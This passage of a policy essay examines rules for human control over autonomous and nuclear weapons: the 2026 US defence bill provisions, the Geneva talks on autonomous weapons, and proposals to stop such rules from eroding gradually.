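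Outsiders also cannot inspect nuclear command systems, so the claim that the line has held depends partly on governments' own accounts. Russia joined neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 statement.

### Congress and autonomous weapons

For other weapons, Congress has so far mostly required information from the Pentagon. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a 2025 law in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex.

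The duty to notify Congress of waivers also covers any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon cannot escape it by reissuing the policy under a new number. But because the duty covers only waivers, Congress could receive fewer notices as control loosened. If a new directive exempted more weapons from senior review, fewer would need a waiver. Congress may also hear about a waiver after the weapon is in use.

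The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in the bill it approved on June 10, 2026, which would turn the directive's review process and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Covered weapons would have to let an operator supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could reveal drift that the text of a rule does not show.

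Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defense bill meant to ensure "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that it would in effect override President Trump's order to update the directive, by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. That probably overstates its effect, because a commander can be responsible for an attack by a weapon that chose its own target, just as a captain is responsible for a collision that happens while he is asleep.

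The requirement to allow supervision is more concrete, but a weapon could meet it with a working stop button and nobody watching. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve. Much would therefore depend on the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

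Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a different bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. The committee mostly followed a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and its Republican majority accepted the text.

None of these 2026 proposals was law by December 8, 2026. The defence bill met obstacles that had little to do with autonomous weapons. House leaders tied their version to a bill on voter eligibility, and the House rejected the terms of debate by 198 to 224 on June 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On July 14, a motion to end debate on whether to take up the Senate committee's bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for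 Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)). The House had passed its version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). That month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to put strong safeguards in the bill.

On December 8 the House prepared a new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It comes with a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The Senate committee's provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs. Negotiators can drop a provision from a compromise without a separate vote.

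### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Governments have been discussing an international line on human control since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a rule that all the others want.

Much of the dispute has been about "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 proposed in 2013. Supporters wanted to require more than a nominal human role. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", arguing that a weapon with less manual control can sometimes hit its intended target more accurately. That is true of some guided missiles, but accuracy does not settle who should choose the target.

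Both phrases are vague standards. Suppose a commander checks that an area of two square kilometres has no civilians in it, then sends a drone to destroy any artillery it finds there during the next 20 minutes. Another commander sends the same drone to search 200 square kilometres for two days. Either might claim to have exercised meaningful control. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed more specific rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on where and for how long others may operate. It still uses the broader phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a warning it issued on November 18, during a conference that was to decide what the talks would do next.

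*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the plan that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, put forward before the conference. Negotiators would meet for 15 days in each of the next two years and complete a "draft protocol", or treaty text, by 2028. Seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' own count, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests that fewer countries supported a binding treaty, though still many.

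On November 21, a day after the conference was due to end, governments agreed to start developing rules. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to draw up a text, but the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from both countries.

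So the conference roughly kept Schialer's timetable but not his commitment to a treaty. This is more progress than further discussion would have been, but there is not yet an international line that could hold or erode. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere by majority vote, as other governments did for landmines in the 1990s, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join.

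The American and Chinese leaders may have reached a broader understanding that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China said more generally in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

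The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was much narrower than the 2026 understanding, but both governments put it in writing. The 2026 understanding has no agreed text, so neither side can show that the other has broken it. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe either an officer who approves each strike or one who switches on a drone swarm in the morning.

### Five possible explanations

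A clear rule makes it easier to see when someone breaks or removes it, but it does not give anyone a reason to object. Human control over nuclear launch may be easier to protect because a person either gave the order or did not, whereas "appropriate" judgment is a matter of degree. But Google's ban on building weapons was also fairly clear, and Google deleted it in 2025. The UN steering rule that required drivers to hold the wheel set exact limits in seconds, and regulators later allowed hands-off driving.

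Whether a rule is in a statute or a directive explains less than one might expect about whether it holds. A statute should be more durable, because one official can sign a new directive while a new law needs a majority in the legislature. But a majority can still change the rule, as Parliament did when it passed a new statute to replace Britain's statutory prohibition on solely automated decisions. The Pentagon, meanwhile, left the substance of its 2012 directive alone for ten years.

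Outside enforcement clearly helped in some cases. The EU's highest court extended the rule on automated decisions to credit scores in *SCHUFA*, and California put human drivers back in Cruise's cars. Both cases involved a specific complaint, about a refused loan in the first and a serious injury in the second. But the regulators who allowed hands-off driving were also independent of the carmakers, so independence lets a regulator refuse a change but doesn't ensure that it will. Nuclear launch, the best example of a line that has held, has no outside enforcer, so outside enforcement cannot explain it.

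Rivals may also share an interest in keeping a human-control line. A mistaken nuclear launch could destroy both countries, so each has a reason to keep a human in control even if it suspects the other of cheating. The rule is unusually stable because it depends little on trust. With conventional weapons, the side that removes the human may gain speed while its enemy bears most of the risk.

An interest that countries share in peacetime can disappear in war. Under a 1936 protocol that the main naval powers accepted, a submarine was not allowed to sink a merchant ship without first getting the ship's crew and passengers to safety. The rule was clear and had the force of a treaty, but Germany soon abandoned it in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Following the rule put a submarine's own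 crew in danger, because a submarine was easy to sink once it surfaced.

The remaining explanation is that few people want to cross the nuclear line, though demand has not always been low. A president can order a launch within minutes, and missile submarines can survive a surprise attack, so a machine that launches by itself adds little. But in the 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. The journalist David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic retaliation system but instead built Perimeter, which left the final launch to a small crew in a bunker. In 2019 two American analysts proposed an automated system for similar reasons, and the general in charge of the Pentagon's AI centre publicly rejected using AI for nuclear command.

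These episodes suggest that the line can hold against some demand for autonomy, but the demand is much stronger for other weapons. The December defence text contains sections on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed ships and on standards for autonomous weapons that protect against small drones.

Nuclear launch combines a plain fact, a shared interest and usually low demand, so we can't tell from this case alone how much each contributes. Self-interest seems the most important, because it explains both restraint without an enforcer and the Soviet decision to keep a crew. If so, the nuclear example gives limited reassurance about a supervised drone boat, whose owner may lose little by removing the supervisor.

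### Making gradual loosening harder

Policymakers cannot give every rule the stakes of nuclear war, but they can make small changes easier to notice and refuse. One proposal would require a written justification for each exemption. The 2023 directive gives no reason for its new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. If the drafters had been required to justify it publicly, they would have had to find a new argument for treating an empty boat like a crewed ship, or drop the exemption.

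A good justification would also cover what the exemption makes easier later. The Volokh Conspiracy post *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* recommends asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a step would give the government. For the drone boats, the answer would include a fleet with working target-selection software and crews used to relying on it. The proposal's weakness is that officials can learn to reuse the same justification for every exemption.

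Comparing each revision with the original rule would help keep people from accepting a large change made in small steps. If an operator's review time is cut gradually from 60 seconds to five, comparing it with the original 60 shows the whole loss. The comparison works well only if it is public, which is difficult when part of the policy is classified. It should also include what people did under the original rule, because the original text may have been stricter or looser than practice.

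An expiry date makes supporters of an exemption defend it again, but it doesn't guarantee a stricter decision. The US Congress let a disputed surveillance power to collect business records lapse in March 2020, but it renewed the main programme for collecting foreigners' communications in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The last renewal widened the range of companies that must help. An expiry date is also less credible once an army has bought 500 boats that depend on the exemption. It should apply only to the exemption, since an expiry date on the whole rule would let the restriction lapse too.

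Independent reviewers can refuse requests that a programme's own managers would approve. To do so, they need information, enough staff and protection from punishment for saying no. The Pentagon's testing office may gain duties while losing most of its money, which would leave a review process that looks strict on paper. California's regulator was in a stronger position with Cruise because it could suspend a permit itself.

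When the concern is reliability, the best of these safeguards is probably to set the conditions for loosening human control in advance, as the trial of the retina software IDx-DR did. A similar rule for drone boats could set a maximum error rate in tests against realistic decoys, run by someone other than the manufacturer. If the boats failed, officials could still relax the limit, but they would have to do so openly.

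This method is a poor fit for lines that do not depend on reliability, because publishing a condition for relaxing a line encourages people to try to meet it. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to start a nuclear war, for example, will not want to publish an error rate at which it would be allowed to.

### Guarantees and bargains

The safeguards above slow down a change. Volokh also considers how to convince people that the later step they fear will not happen, so that they can accept a useful first step. His main example is a constitutional right to own guns.

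A firm ban on AI launch decisions could work like a constitutional rule, although the US Constitution has no rule on human control of weapons. Officers who fear automated launch might accept AI in warning systems if they were sure that a person would always decide whether to launch. That could help, since better warning may prevent a mistake. But it could also make people less careful about warning systems, where the ban gives little protection.

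A guarantee meant to prevent slippage can also cause it. Volokh warns that a constitutional right may change attitudes and lead judges or voters to protect it ever more broadly, until even the modest first step is undone. Similarly, a ban on automated nuclear launch might make people more willing to restrict other autonomous weapons. Campaigners would welcome that, but a government may refuse the ban if it expects wider restrictions to follow.

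Another option is a bargain that gives each side something. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, Volokh suggests pairing a new gun control with the relaxation of an old one, so that neither side gains political momentum by looking like the winner. The Senate committee's bill resembles such a bargain in some ways. It would write requirements for human judgment and testing into law, but it also endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

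Volokh leaves open whether such deals last without constitutional protection. Congress passes a defence act every year, so it could revise either half of this bargain within 12 months. The testing half may be easier to undo, because a later Congress can cut a testing budget in a single line, while weapons are hard to give up once the military has bought them. A bargain would be safer if the money for new weapons depended on the tests.

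### Obsolete and evaded lines

The main objection to firm lines is that technology will make them useless or harmful. Senator Mike Rounds, who expects any policy in this area to be outdated within months, told NOTUS that lawmakers must also consider what adversaries are developing. If an enemy attacks with too many drones for a crew to approve each shot, a rule requiring approval may get the crew killed. Commanders would then ignore the rule, and people might take the remaining rules less seriously.

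The objection is strongest against rules that specify a technique, such as "hands on the wheel", which was a reasonable test of attention before cars had cameras that could track a driver's eyes. It is weaker against rules that specify who makes a decision, because "a person must order a nuclear launch" means much the same with a 1960s computer as with a modern AI model. Drafters can also limit an exception to the case that needs it, such as incoming missiles, and keep the approval rule elsewhere.

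Evasion of a human-control rule is harder to prevent. A company can nominally comply by adding an employee who only clicks "confirm", and a government could in theory do something similar with nuclear weapons. Suppose a president switches on a system that will launch if it detects explosions on American soil and loses contact with Washington. The president could claim to have made the decision in advance, even though no human would have assessed the actual attack. A careful law would require that, after the warning arrives, a person decides whether to launch and has the power to refuse.

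That requirement combines a factual test with a standard. An investigator can check whether a person gave the order after the warning, but must judge whether that person had a real chance to refuse. Applying the standard can expose some evasion that the factual test would miss. If officials later weaken the standard, a person must still give the order after the warning unless officials openly remove that rule too.
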